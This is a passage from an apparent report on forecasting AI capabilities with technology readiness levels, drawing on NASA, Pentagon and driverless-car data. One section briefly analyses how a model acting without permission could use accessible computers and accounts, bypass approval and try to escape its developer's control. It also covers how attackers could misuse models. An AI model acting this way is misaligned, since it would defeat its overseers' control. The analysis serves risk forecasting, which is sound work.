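| 4 to 8 | 6.0 | √(0.25 + 1 + 1 + 2.25) = 2.1 |

If the total time follows a normal distribution, as Metcalf and colleagues assumed, 20% of such components will reach level 8 within 4.2 years, 80% within 7.8 and 95% within 9.5. The later figures matter most for a warhead because a few slow components can delay the whole weapon. The analysts treated the first-production phase as starting when 80% of components had reached level 8 and ending when 95% had.

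Adding the squares is correct only if a slow step doesn't make other slow steps more likely, and NASA's early steps suggest that it sometimes does. In the extreme case, where slow components are equally slow at every step, the standard deviations add up to 4.0 years, and the 95% figure rises from 9.5 years to 12.6. The normal distribution may also underestimate the worst delays, because it is symmetrical, while NASA's times include many short ones and a few very long ones.

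Many of the components also had gaps in their records. If one was at level 4 in quarter 24 of the database and next appeared at level 6 in quarter 31, the analysts assumed it had reached level 5 about halfway between, in quarter 28. Filling the gaps this way changed the total times by less than half a quarter. The analysts recommend using the unfilled records to study a single step between levels.

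### GPS and talking to a car

Individual histories show what the averages leave out. Crépin and colleagues give this one for GPS, based on work by Smoker and Smith:

| Level | Event | Years after previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers work out Sputnik's orbit from the Doppler shift of its signal | – |
| 2 | Transit, the first satellite navigation system | 6.0 |
| 3 | Timation, the first three-dimensional one | 5.0 |
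| 4 | Early Air Force and Navy satellites pass their tests | 1.1 |
| 5 | Receivers work with simulated satellites | 2.0 |
| 6 | A first-generation GPS satellite works with receivers | 2.2 |
| 7 | Three second-generation satellites work with receivers | 3.3 |
| 8 | Enough satellites are in orbit for initial operation | 1.8 |
| 9 | The full set of 24 satellites is in operation | 1.3 |

The times add up to 22.7 years, but about 37 years passed between the launch of Sputnik in 1957 and GPS becoming fully operational in 1995. The table has no calendar dates, so the missing 15 years or so could belong to any step. The starting point is also debatable. Transit was a complete navigation system that the US Navy used for decades, so it reached level 9 in its own right, but in the history of GPS it counts as level 2.

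Ford's voice controls, which let a driver work the radio or the windows by speaking, took 16 years to get from level 3 to level 9. They were at levels 3 to 5 in 1983, and Ford didn't tie them to a particular car until 1993. By then processors were fast enough, memory was cheap enough, and customers wanted more features with less distraction. The controls reached level 8 in 1995 and appeared in Jaguars of the 1999 model year. The average transition time for car parts would have been of very little use to an engineer in 1983, because the controls depended on progress in computing.

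### The technologies that never arrived

All 19 technologies in the NASA data reached at least level 6, and nobody collected times for technologies that failed before then. El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge that their models therefore can't forecast whether a project will end early. The weapons data have a similar problem. They came mainly from two programmes close to completion and one about halfway through, so the components that had already reached level 7 or 8 tended to be the easy ones. Metcalf and colleagues write that their data "will miss the components that caused the program to slip schedule".

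This is survivor bias, and it can be large. Suppose ten technologies reach level 6 in the same year. Six years later, four have reached level 7, after 1, 1, 2 and 4 years. Three are still in testing and three have lost their funding. A forecaster who counts only the four that reached level 7 would find a median of 1.5 years, and might give the next technology a 50% chance of reaching level 7 within that time. But only two of the original ten, or 20%, did so.

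The remedy is to record every technology that enters a level and keep it in the data even if it never leaves. A technology still in testing after six years then counts as taking more than six years. If a forecast has a deadline, a cancelled project counts as having missed it.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks energy technologies from the initial idea onwards, updates their status every year, and keeps the ones that haven't moved in its database. According to the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), about 40% of almost 400 designs and components that weren't yet on the market have moved up a maturity step since 2020. If the rate was constant over roughly five years, about 10% of those remaining moved up each year, and it would take nearly seven years for half of the original group to move. Only 3% of the technologies in the database moved up two steps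 in five years.

These maturity steps are wider than readiness levels; one, for example, runs from a large prototype to a demonstration. But the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure for readiness levels, with about 50 technologies, or roughly 10%, moving up each year. That is far slower than at NASA, where moving up a level typically takes a year. Part of the difference must come from energy hardware, which is often huge and expensive, and from technologies in the database that are already at the top of the scale. Part of it probably comes from counting technologies that are stuck.

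### Why nobody should average the levels

Readiness levels form an ordinal scale, so the numbers show the order of the steps but not the distance between them. A technology at level 8 is more mature than one at level 4, but not twice as mature, and an average of several levels has no definite meaning. Analysts still average them because they want a single number for a programme with many parts.

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, did this for 28 NASA programmes. They averaged the levels of each programme's parts, weighted by cost, and dropped the decimals, so that 4.62 became 4. Programmes that started at level 4 overran their schedules by 78% on average. The figure was 57% at level 5, 20% at level 6, 19% at level 7 and 7% at level 8. The curve they fitted was

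slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

with an R² of 0.94. R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, so this looks like an excellent fit. But the curve goes through five averages instead of 28 programmes, and averaging hides most of the scatter. At every level at least one programme finished almost on schedule, while the worst overran by roughly two and a half times the average. Dubos and colleagues themselves advised caution about the R² because they had so little data.

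Edmund Conrow, a specialist in risk management, was more sceptical. In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011), he checked several of Dubos and colleagues' claims against the same 28 programmes. El-Khoury and Kenley report other re-analyses by him. Regressing schedule change on readiness level with the study's data gave an R² of 0.26, so the level accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Repeating Dubos and colleagues' calculations gave R² values of 0.52 and 0.02, after an adjustment that penalises models fitted to few data points. El-Khoury and Kenley don't explain why those two figures are so far apart. Even so, the link between level and delay looks much weaker than first published.

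Conrow also tried to work out the missing distances. For *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients* (Conrow, 2011), experts compared the maturity of all 36 pairs of levels, and a standard procedure, the analytic hierarchy process, turned their answers into one number per level. Conrow then fitted a curve to the numbers:

adjusted TRL = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

| TRL | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
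|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.85 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 6.49 | 9.09 |

On this scale, the step from 8 to 9 is about 30 times as large as the step from 1 to 2. The ordinary level numbers are off by 166% on average. The curve fits the experts' numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but this shows only that it summarises their opinions well. El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that an expert can mean anything definite by calling level 9 "2.5 times more mature" than level 6. They would rather ask about something measurable, such as the odds of finishing on time.

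Averaging is still misleading with the adjusted numbers. A satellite might have two equally expensive parts, one at level 9 and one at level 3. Its ordinary average is 6, the same as for a satellite with both parts at level 6. Its adjusted average is 4.88, which corresponds to a level slightly above 7. This makes it look more mature than the second satellite, even though it can't fly until somebody turns a laboratory experiment into a working part.

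Fahimian and Behdinan (2017), in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design*, used time instead of the experts' opinions to measure the distances between levels. They applied the same procedure to the seven NASA technologies whose records stop at level 6 and got different distances for each. A method for inspecting materials without damaging them moved up steadily, at about a year per level. A fibre seal for engines took between 1 and 1.5 years for each of its first four steps and 6 years for the fifth, so no single curve could describe both technologies.

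Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, measured the steps by spending on NASA missions and found the largest ones between levels 6 and 8. Conrow's experts put the largest between 8 and 9. The steps are all about equal when measured by the median times of the 19 technologies. The right distances to use depend on whether someone wants to measure time, money or an expert's sense of maturity.

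Analysts can avoid the problem by treating the levels as ordered categories. The consultancy Technopolis Group did this with data from energy innovation programmes to estimate each project's chance of reaching level 7 or higher. The best predictors were a project's starting level, expected final level and length. The amount of funding made no significant difference once the model included these. Technopolis then combined the probabilities to estimate how many projects in a portfolio would succeed. For example, if three projects have chances of 20%, 50% and 70%, and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 88%.

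### How much is left to do

A technology at level 6 can have years of expensive work ahead, while one at level 2 may need only routine engineering. Two other scales are meant to measure this difficulty. Mankins proposed the research and development degree of difficulty in 1998, and James Bilbro proposed the advancement degree of difficulty in 2007. El-Khoury and Kenley describe both as complements to readiness levels.

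A worksheet from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers, has users rate the difficulty of a technology's next advance from 1 ("well within" reach) to 5 ("breakthrough required"). Users separately estimate when the technology will reach its next level, in bands from 0–6 months to more than 24 months. This estimate is close to a forecast. If users gave a probability for each band instead of picking one, someone could score the estimate later.

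Difficulty ratings are ordinal too, and people misuse them in the same way. Mankins later proposed an index that multiplies the number of levels a technology still has to climb by its difficulty and importance, then averages the result over all the technologies in a system. El-Khoury and Kenley object that this treats every step between levels as the same size, so going from level 2 to 4 counts as much as going from 6 to 8.

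### Which parts carry over to AI

The durations in years probably don't apply to AI. Most of NASA's 19 technologies were hardware, and people had to build each version and book a wind tunnel or an aircraft to test it. Software usually moves faster. Klessova and Engell, in *Predicting the Efforts to Progress on the TRL Scale*, studied 38 industrial developments based on information technology. The effort per level rose as the technologies matured, and they expect it to rise more steeply for physical technologies such as sensors than for purely digital ones. They advise each field to work out its own figures from past projects.

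NASA's data weakly support the same conclusion. Two air traffic tools that were mostly software were among the four fastest of the 19 technologies to reach level 6, taking 1.6 and 2.1 years. But another of the four was grooves cut into runways, which involve no software.

A bigger difference is that engineers developed the solar array and the tiltrotor on purpose, one stage at a time. AI developers mostly train general models, and a dangerous capability can appear as a side effect. A new model might succeed in a realistic test when its predecessor failed a laboratory one, so the capability would move up several levels on the day of the model's release. The recorded time between levels would then depend on how often companies release models and how soon somebody tests them. If evaluators ran the harder test a year late, the records would show a year-long transition even though the model could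 have passed both tests at release.

The pace of AI also depends on computing power, training methods and money, all of which can change within a few years. Ford's engineers waited a decade for better computers, then went from a specific plan to a finished technology in two years. The median transition time from that decade would have badly misled anyone forecasting the next two years. Data on how long AI systems have taken to get from test results to real use are a better starting point than data on aircraft parts.

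The methods should carry over more easily. Forecasters can record when a capability reaches each level, include capabilities that haven't moved, and report medians and percentiles instead of means. They shouldn't average a model's levels in cyberattack and biology into an overall danger level, because a low level in one doesn't make the other safer.

They would have to use the low percentiles, though, because safeguards have to be ready in case a dangerous capability arrives early. Warhead managers look at the 80th and 95th percentiles because a warhead's schedule depends on its slowest components. In the invented example above, where the average was 6 years, a company that wanted no more than a 20% chance of being caught unprepared would need its safeguards in place within 4.2 years.

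## Why many working prototypes are never deployed

All of NASA's 19 technologies reached at least level 6, but many others never get past a working prototype. Technology funders call the stage between a working prototype and regular use the valley of death. It covers roughly levels 4 to 7, from parts that work together in a laboratory to a prototype that works in real conditions. If dangerous AI capabilities have to get through a similarly difficult stage, a worrying test result might come years before any harm, which would give companies time to build safeguards.

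### Where the money runs out

The phrase "valley of death" dates to at least 1996, when Frank, Sink, Mynatt and colleagues published *Surviving the "valley of death"*. American politicians soon adopted it. Ford, in *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence*, traces the image to a September 1998 House Science Committee report. Vern Ehlers, a physicist in Congress, used the image to dramatise how hard it is to turn an invention into a product.

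Lewis Branscomb and Philip Auerswald studied the gap in *Between Invention and Innovation* (2002), a report for NIST, the US standards agency. Research budgets pay for an idea and the first demonstration that it works, and investors pay for a product with a convincing business case. Few people pay for the work in between, which can take years. Gerald Adolph, a consultant, told one of their workshops that the gap starts when a project costs enough that managers ask what they will get for the money, but nobody can tell them yet.

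Part of the problem is the handover from researchers to the people who will make and sell the technology. Academic scientists have little incentive to spend years making an invention cheaper and more reliable, and investors often can't judge the technical claims. Jeff Sohl, who studies private investors, told Branscomb and Auerswald that investors had money but lacked the information to find good projects. Some inventions also depend on things the inventor can't supply, such as a network of filling stations for hydrogen cars.

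### Three aircraft technologies that stalled at level 6

Riblets are tiny grooves in an aircraft's skin that reduce drag. In 1986 NASA covered part of a Learjet with a plastic film of riblets and measured 8% less drag, which brought the technology to readiness level 6. But the film had to survive years of wear on a working airliner, and airlines would have had to maintain it. *Total Technology Readiness Level* (Yu, Wahls and colleagues, 2021) describes how these problems stalled riblets for decades. In 2021 Lufthansa Technik and the chemical company BASF announced that they would fit riblets to Lufthansa Cargo's Boeing 777 freighters in 2022.

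Yu and colleagues, who worked at NASA, Boeing and a consultancy, give two more examples, both from test flights of a Boeing 757 in 2015. One was a set of coatings to keep insects from sticking to the wing and spoiling the airflow. The coatings worked well in many ways when the team tested them side by side in Shreveport, Louisiana, which has a lot of insects. But they were awkward to apply and maintain, and they changed the colour of the wing, which would have clashed with airlines' paint schemes.

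The other was active flow control, which blows jets of air over the tail so that future aircraft could have smaller, lighter tails. It worked, and NASA and Boeing agreed that it had reached level 6. However, the test aircraft needed an external heat exchanger to supply the air, and the engineers hadn't worked out how to manufacture the system or fit it into a normal aircraft. Certification would also have needed much more work, because a fault in the tail can bring down an aircraft.

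Yu and colleagues say many working prototypes are never deployed because researchers learn the practical requirements too late to meet them. Aircraft designers generally consider only technologies near level 6, and they set most of these requirements after that. Boeing was building up to 60 of its 737s a month in 2019, so a part that saves fuel but slows the assembly line may be worthless.

These three cases show that a rating of 6 can be correct and still leave out most of what an airline cares about. They can't show how often technologies stall at level 6, because there are only three and they were chosen to support a new assessment method. Even certified engines can be unreliable. According to Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready*, Pratt & Whitney put its PW1000G engines through 26,500 test cycles, and they still had significant problems in service.

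### Military prototypes without a budget

The Pentagon has better figures, because it pays for prototypes and is also the customer. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, signed 450 prototype agreements between 2016 and 2023. According to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), 62 of them led to production contracts. Dividing 62 by 450 understates the success rate, because some prototypes weren't finished and others were alternatives for the same project. Of the projects with at least one finished prototype, 51% went into production.

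Officials told GAO that a prototype can work and still fail to get long-term funding. Prototype projects for two small undersea vehicles were completed in 2019. The Navy awarded a production contract for one in 2023, but the other still had no buyer.

Part of the delay comes from the budget process, which can take almost two years from proposing a project to funding it. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) describes several cases in which military commanders asked for a technology that was ready, but none of the services had budgeted for it. GAO had also pointed out that buyers may want a more mature technology than researchers are willing to provide, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015).

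Other Pentagon prototyping programmes look far more successful. In 2023, 42 of 50 projects (84%) succeeded, as did 11 of 14 (79%) in 2024, but these programmes count a project as a success when a military service takes the prototype into one of its own programmes, which may be long before any soldier uses it. In an earlier review, GAO found that about a quarter of projects had gone to organisations such as test centres for further development, and that most of the programmes it reviewed didn't track what happened next. GAO (2015) also couldn't give a reliable success rate for 150 completed programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, because DARPA defined success inconsistently. Anyone who forecasts that a technology will be "deployed" therefore has to say whether a contract, a transfer or actual use counts.

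Starting production programmes earlier doesn't guarantee that prototypes will be deployed. The Pentagon has a fast track for programmes that should take no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies, and that some ended without producing anything the military could use.

### Whether grants get companies across

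If the main problem is money, grants should help. Testing this requires estimating how the winners would have done without a grant. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) does this for the US Energy Department's grants to small companies by comparing applicants ranked just above and just below the cutoff for winning, a method called regression discontinuity design. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, about 11 companies on average, without knowing how many will win. Companies close to the cutoff should be very similar, so any later difference between those that won and those that didn't is probably due to the grant.

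The department awards grants in two phases. A Phase 1 grant was worth up to $150,000 in 2013 and paid for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the study, found that a Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Howell's 2019 report to the department, which used data on more than 4,500 applicants, found that the grant also increased revenue by about 15% and the number of employees by about 19%.

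The companies seem to have benefited from the prototyping money, not the prestige of winning. Santoleri and colleagues found similar effects in Europe, where companies that got an official seal of quality but no money did no better than before.

A Phase 2 grant paid up to $1 million for two years of larger or later-stage demonstrations, so it was the grant aimed at the valley of death. It led to more patents, but Howell found no significant effect on revenue, employment or wages. Each competition had too few applicants for her to use the ranking, so she simply compared winners with losers. If the winners were better companies to begin with, this comparison would have made the grant look more effective than it was.

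The Phase 2 grant may have done little because of who applied. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research, Howell writes that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners didn't apply for Phase 2, and that a disproportionate number of these already had venture capital. The rules also excluded companies that had changed their strategy or were mostly owned by investors. The study shows that small grants help companies grow, but Howell had no data on whether anyone ended up using the technologies.

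Howell's work on the US Air Force does measure whether technology gets used. The Air Force ran conventional competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft, alongside open ones in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. The open competitions attracted different companies, which explains part of the result, but winning one also had more effect among companies that entered both kinds. Howell suggests this is partly because companies could point out opportunities the Air Force hadn't noticed.

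### Is it really a valley?

The valley metaphor implies that money is easier to find on either side, as the Phoenix Center, a think tank, pointed out in a study for the US Commerce Department. It also implies a straight path from research to product. But the corporate managers and investors interviewed for Branscomb and Auerswald's study described parallel projects, returns to earlier stages, and help from developments at other companies. Branscomb and Auerswald preferred the metaphor of a "Darwinian Sea", in which many ideas compete and most die.

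*A Policy Framed Analysis of the Valley of Death*, a study of inventions at American universities, found a funding gap at every stage of development, not just in the middle. Many inventions may fail because they aren't good enough, in which case more funding for the middle stages won't help them.

This criticism is even stronger for AI. A company might release a model as a coding assistant, and evaluators might find a few months later that it can also break into networks. By then, everyone who uses the assistant already has access to that capability. A forecaster who expected the usual delay between prototype and product would be wrong, because the product was released before evaluators found the capability.

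### Twenty years of driverless cars

Driverless cars are an AI technology that did spend a long time in the valley. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one got about seven miles into a course of more than 140. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 six vehicles completed a course through mock city streets with other traffic, a demonstration that would probably count as level 6.

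Developers soon began predicting self-driving cars earlier than they could deliver them. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By July 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). In October Tesla was aiming to offer unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert,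 2026).

Waymo is much further along, with more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. A year later, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and fixes. So Waymo's cars are at level 9 on city streets, but their level on freeways is debatable.

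The main obstacle was reliability, because a driverless car has to handle rare situations as well as ordinary ones. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles. If an event hasn't happened in n miles, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n per mile. A company would need around 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, and the winner of the 2005 race had driven 132 miles. Even 380,000 miles without an incident only rules out incident rates above about one per 127,000 miles.

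Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older versions drove many of the miles. He also pointed out that remote staff still help cars that run into trouble.

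### Who can skip the valley

Waymo has to satisfy passengers, regulators and everyone else on the road. Much less is required of an attacker who needs only an occasional success, a developer using its own model internally, or a model acting without permission. The causes of the valley suggest how long each would be delayed. These delays are inferred rather than measured, but dated cases can test them.

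**Rising cost** would hold back an attacker less than it does an aircraft maker, because the AI developer has already paid to train the model. A criminal can rent access or download a free model, and going from one target to a hundred mostly takes more computing time. An attacker who wants to make a pathogen still has to pay for a laboratory and materials. A developer using its own model already has the computers. A model acting without permission can use whatever computers and accounts it has access to, but would need to find more to run elsewhere.

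**The handover** from developer to user mostly disappears. Engineers at an AI company can start using a model the day it finishes training, and they know it better than any customer would. A model acting on its own needs no handover. A skilled hacker can also use a tool as soon as they have built it, but a gang that sells tools to less skilled criminals still has to make them easy to use.

Attackers probably differ most from ordinary companies in how much reliability and maintenance they need. No company could sell a product that failed 98% of the time, but an attacker loses very little from a failed attempt and can keep trying. If a model breaks into 2% of the networks it attacks, an attacker who tries 100 networks has an 87% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

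That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If every company has fixed the flaw the model relies on, 100 attempts are no better than one. Failed attempts can also alert defenders. Reliability matters much more in biology, where each attempt may take weeks and the attacker may not be able to tell whether it worked.

A developer can also use a fairly unreliable model if staff can check the results. For example, they can have the model try the same programming task ten times and keep a version that passes the tests, though this won't catch mistakes the tests miss.

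How reliable a model must be to cause harm by acting without permission depends on the task. Deleting the wrong files takes only one bad decision, and a model that makes millions of decisions a day has many chances to make one. Escaping its developer's control for months would take a long series of successes. If a plan has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the plan works only about 8% of the time, unless the model can notice its mistakes and recover.

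**Certification** doesn't stop an attacker, who won't ask for approval. A regulator that checks products before sale may never see a model that a company uses only internally, although the company may have its own rules. A model acting without permission also bypasses approval, so stopping it depends on whether its developer restricts its access and notices what it is doing.

Defenders have to wait for approval. A hospital that wants an AI system to repair its software has to find the money, test the system and make sure it won't shut down any medical equipment. If attackers can use the same capability immediately, the gap between prototype and deployment makes the hospital less safe.

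**Lack of a buyer** isn't a problem for a developer that wants the model for its own work, or for a terrorist who isn't trying to make money. It may still slow down ordinary criminals. A gang that already makes plenty of money from fake emails and stolen passwords has little reason to learn a new method, even one that works.

If this reasoning is right, criminals should start using a new hacking capability within months of the first convincing test, well before most companies can use it for defence. Misuse in biology should take longer, because laboratory work is still slow and expensive. If attackers also wait years, something else must be holding them back, such as a lack of skill or interest. Until there are enough cases to tell, forecasters should give separate dates for attackers and ordinary companies, and shouldn't treat slow commercial adoption as a sign that misuse is far away.

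## Readiness scales adapted to AI

NASA's original levels fit AI badly, and researchers have been adapting them since at least 2019. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) lists nine adaptations, including one for clinical AI and one for companies adopting AI. The European Commission's version is especially useful because it came with ratings from 2020, which are now old enough to check.

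### Why the original levels don't fit

A solar wing that has unrolled twenty times in a cold vacuum chamber will probably unroll again. AI systems are less predictable because their performance depends on how closely real conditions resemble their training data. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) give the example of a target-recognition system that works well in clear weather but fails in fog. The system could earn level 7 after a demonstration in clear weather, without anyone learning that it fails in fog. They add that it is hard to anticipate where an AI system will stop working, whereas machines usually fail in repeatable ways.

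Many AI models also give different results from one run to the next. One successful test shows that a model can do something, but it takes many tests to find out how often it succeeds.

A general model has many uses, each at its own readiness level, so the level for one use is not the level of the model as a whole. The same model might be at level 9 for writing code, because programmers use it every day, and at level 4 for planning chemistry experiments, because only one laboratory has tried it.

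A new version of a model can change all of these levels. Assessors can't safely keep the old ratings, because retraining can make a model worse at some tasks as well as better at others. Browne and Bailey point out that a system that was ready when the military deployed it can later become unready.

### Readiness against generality

*AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, kept the nine levels but accounted for a technology's many uses by rating it several times, at increasing levels of generality, meaning the range of tasks and conditions it has to handle. It rated a robot that only vacuums floors at level 9, robots that handle household objects, for example to fold laundry, at level 3, and a robot that could do most of the housework at level 1. Plotted against generality, these ratings form a falling curve.

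Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo rated the readiness of twelve technologies, from facial recognition to software that negotiates, using published research and existing products. Each rating is for the best system anywhere, because competitors quickly copy digital technology. A panel of specialists then commented on the ratings, and the charts show disagreements as error bars. The report calls the panel independent, but 14 of its 16 members worked at the European Commission or the Polytechnic University of Valencia, as the three researchers did.

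The charts were also meant to aid forecasting. A flat curve suggests that the basic ideas already exist, so progress towards general versions should be fairly smooth. A steep drop suggests that progress still requires a fundamental discovery. On this basis, self-driving cars and facial recognition looked promising, while cleaning robots and software that learns by watching people looked difficult.

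Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the curve depends on how someone defines the levels of generality. Splitting one difficult step into three smaller ones flattens the curve without any change in the technology. This is a serious weakness in a forecasting method, because two people could draw different curves from the same facts and make opposite predictions.

### How the 2020 ratings have held up

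Three of the twelve technologies are fairly easy to compare with what AI does in late 2026. The 2026 levels in this table are rough estimates and don't come from a formal assessment.

| Technology | Level in 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that drive themselves in limited conditions | 5–7 | 9 on city streets where Waymo operates |
| Cars that drive themselves anywhere | 1–3 | Still low |
| Assistants that can discuss any topic, learn a user's habits and anticipate needs | 1–3 | 9 for conversation, less clear for the rest |
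| Software that learns a task in any field from a few demonstrations | 2 | Much higher, but not reliably 9 |

The ratings for cars have held up best. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, so the rating of 5–7 for driverless cars in limited conditions may already have been too low, but the direction was right. The low rating for cars that can drive anywhere still looks reasonable, since Waymo has had to pause its freeway rides. The rating for cars that need a driver ready to take over can't be checked, because the chart's caption gives levels 5 to 7 and the text gives level 8.

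Assistants have advanced much faster. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues described the most general kind as able to hold professional conversations on any topic. People now have such conversations every day with models such as Claude and Gemini. These models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2020 report said such assistants might move up the readiness scale rapidly because companies were investing heavily in them.

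However, its history of simpler voice assistants would have suggested a slower pace. Those assistants were at levels 1 to 3 in the 1990s, 3 to 7 in the 2000s and 7 to 9 in the 2010s. At the same pace, general assistants would have been prototypes in the 2020s and products in the 2030s, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The level 2 rating for learning by demonstration is the most outdated. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues didn't expect a breakthrough to level 9 in the near term, partly because researchers had worked on the problem for decades. They expected such software to transform programmers' work if it ever arrived. Language models can now pick up many tasks from a few written examples, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. These models aren't quite the technology in the report, which was supposed to copy a task reliably after seeing someone do it, but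 they clearly make level 2 out of date.

A second edition, *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), did not reflect the change. It left learning by demonstration at level 2. It also left software with broad knowledge and common sense at level 1, because "nothing resembling true common-sense reasoning" had appeared even in research. ChatGPT came out the same year, but people still argue about whether language models have common sense, so the level 1 rating is harder to mark as wrong.

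Learning by demonstration has probably advanced further than cars, the opposite of what its steep curve and the flat curve for cars suggested. The charts were probably misleading because they treat each technology as separate, whereas the same language models improved assistants, programming tools and learning from examples at about the same time. A forecaster who treats the probabilities of ten AI capabilities as independent could make the same mistake and be wrong about most of them at once.

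Three technologies are too few to calculate a success rate, and these three stand out partly because they have changed visibly. The 2020 projections also had no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them. The ratings were still worth publishing because they are specific enough that a reader six years later can see which were wrong.

### Levels that can go down

Alexander Lavin and colleagues designed a scale for machine learning, published in 2022, that follows a project from theory to maintenance. Vasquez and colleagues match its ten levels to the following evidence:

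| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Principles, but no experiments |
| 1 | First experiments on sample or artificial data |
| 2 | Proof of principle on benchmarks or in simulation |
| 3 | Parts working together, with code good enough for a prototype |
| 4 | Tests on real data from the intended use |
| 5 | A working part of a larger process, ready for researchers to hand over to a product team |
| 6–7 | A prototype in real use, such as a pilot |
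| 8 | A complete system that has passed its tests |
| 9 | Sustained use, with monitoring and maintenance |

Reviewers from several disciplines decide whether a project moves up a level. A project can also go back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. Suppose a hospital is piloting a level 7 model that reads X-rays, and the model starts missing fractures because images from the hospital's new scanners look different. The team could send the model back to level 4, collect images from the new scanners and retest it.

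NASA's assessors can lower a rating too, but on this scale returning to a lower level is a normal part of development. That suits hacking, where defences keep changing. A record of these switchbacks would also show how long a capability usually lasts before defenders catch up.

Level 9 requires more than it does at NASA. The team has to monitor the incoming data for changes and have a plan for retraining the model. Under Vasquez and colleagues' version of this rule, a product launched without any monitoring stays at level 8, however many people use it.

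### Minimum standards and trust

Browne and Bailey worry that good test results can hide other problems. They propose that a military AI system should have to meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria before deployment:

- **Alignment:** it keeps to its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. An armed drone, for example, has to respect a ceasefire.
- **Justified confidence:** test results, including results from unusual conditions, show that it is reliable enough for the task.
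- **Governance:** someone is accountable for it, monitors it and can switch it off.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data are accurate and varied enough for the mission.
- **Human readiness:** its users have the training to know when to rely on it.

A high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. The required score depends on the use, so a 5% error rate might be acceptable in a system that gives advice but not in one that controls a weapon. Browne and Bailey admit that nobody can fully guarantee alignment, and that it may take thousands of simulated missions to justify confidence in a system.

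The proposal covers narrow systems such as image classifiers and route planners, and explicitly excludes artificial general intelligence. Browne and Bailey argue that existing tools make the proposal feasible, but they don't report a trial. Vasquez and colleagues report that, in case studies for an earlier version, commercial products at readiness level 9 could score as low as 1 once assessors considered AI's particular risks.

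In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues rate trust on a separate scale. They worked for a group set up by NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. Their first scale rates a spacecraft's ability to make its own decisions, from 1 to 9. Each level has requirements for how well the software has performed in tests, how realistic the test environment was, how finished the code is and how well operators can work with the software.

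The second scale, also from 1 to 9, rates whether people find the system's behaviour acceptable and understandable. Its designers judge this at levels 1 and 2, and its testers at levels 3 and 4. Operators judge it from level 5 onwards, first in simulation and eventually in real use, including situations known to cause errors. Level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators.

Plotting one scale against the other shows where people trust a system too much or too little, and both mistakes are common. Hobbs and colleagues describe a study in which a pilot expected that pilots would switch off an automated system after it made a single mistake, even though it could help them.

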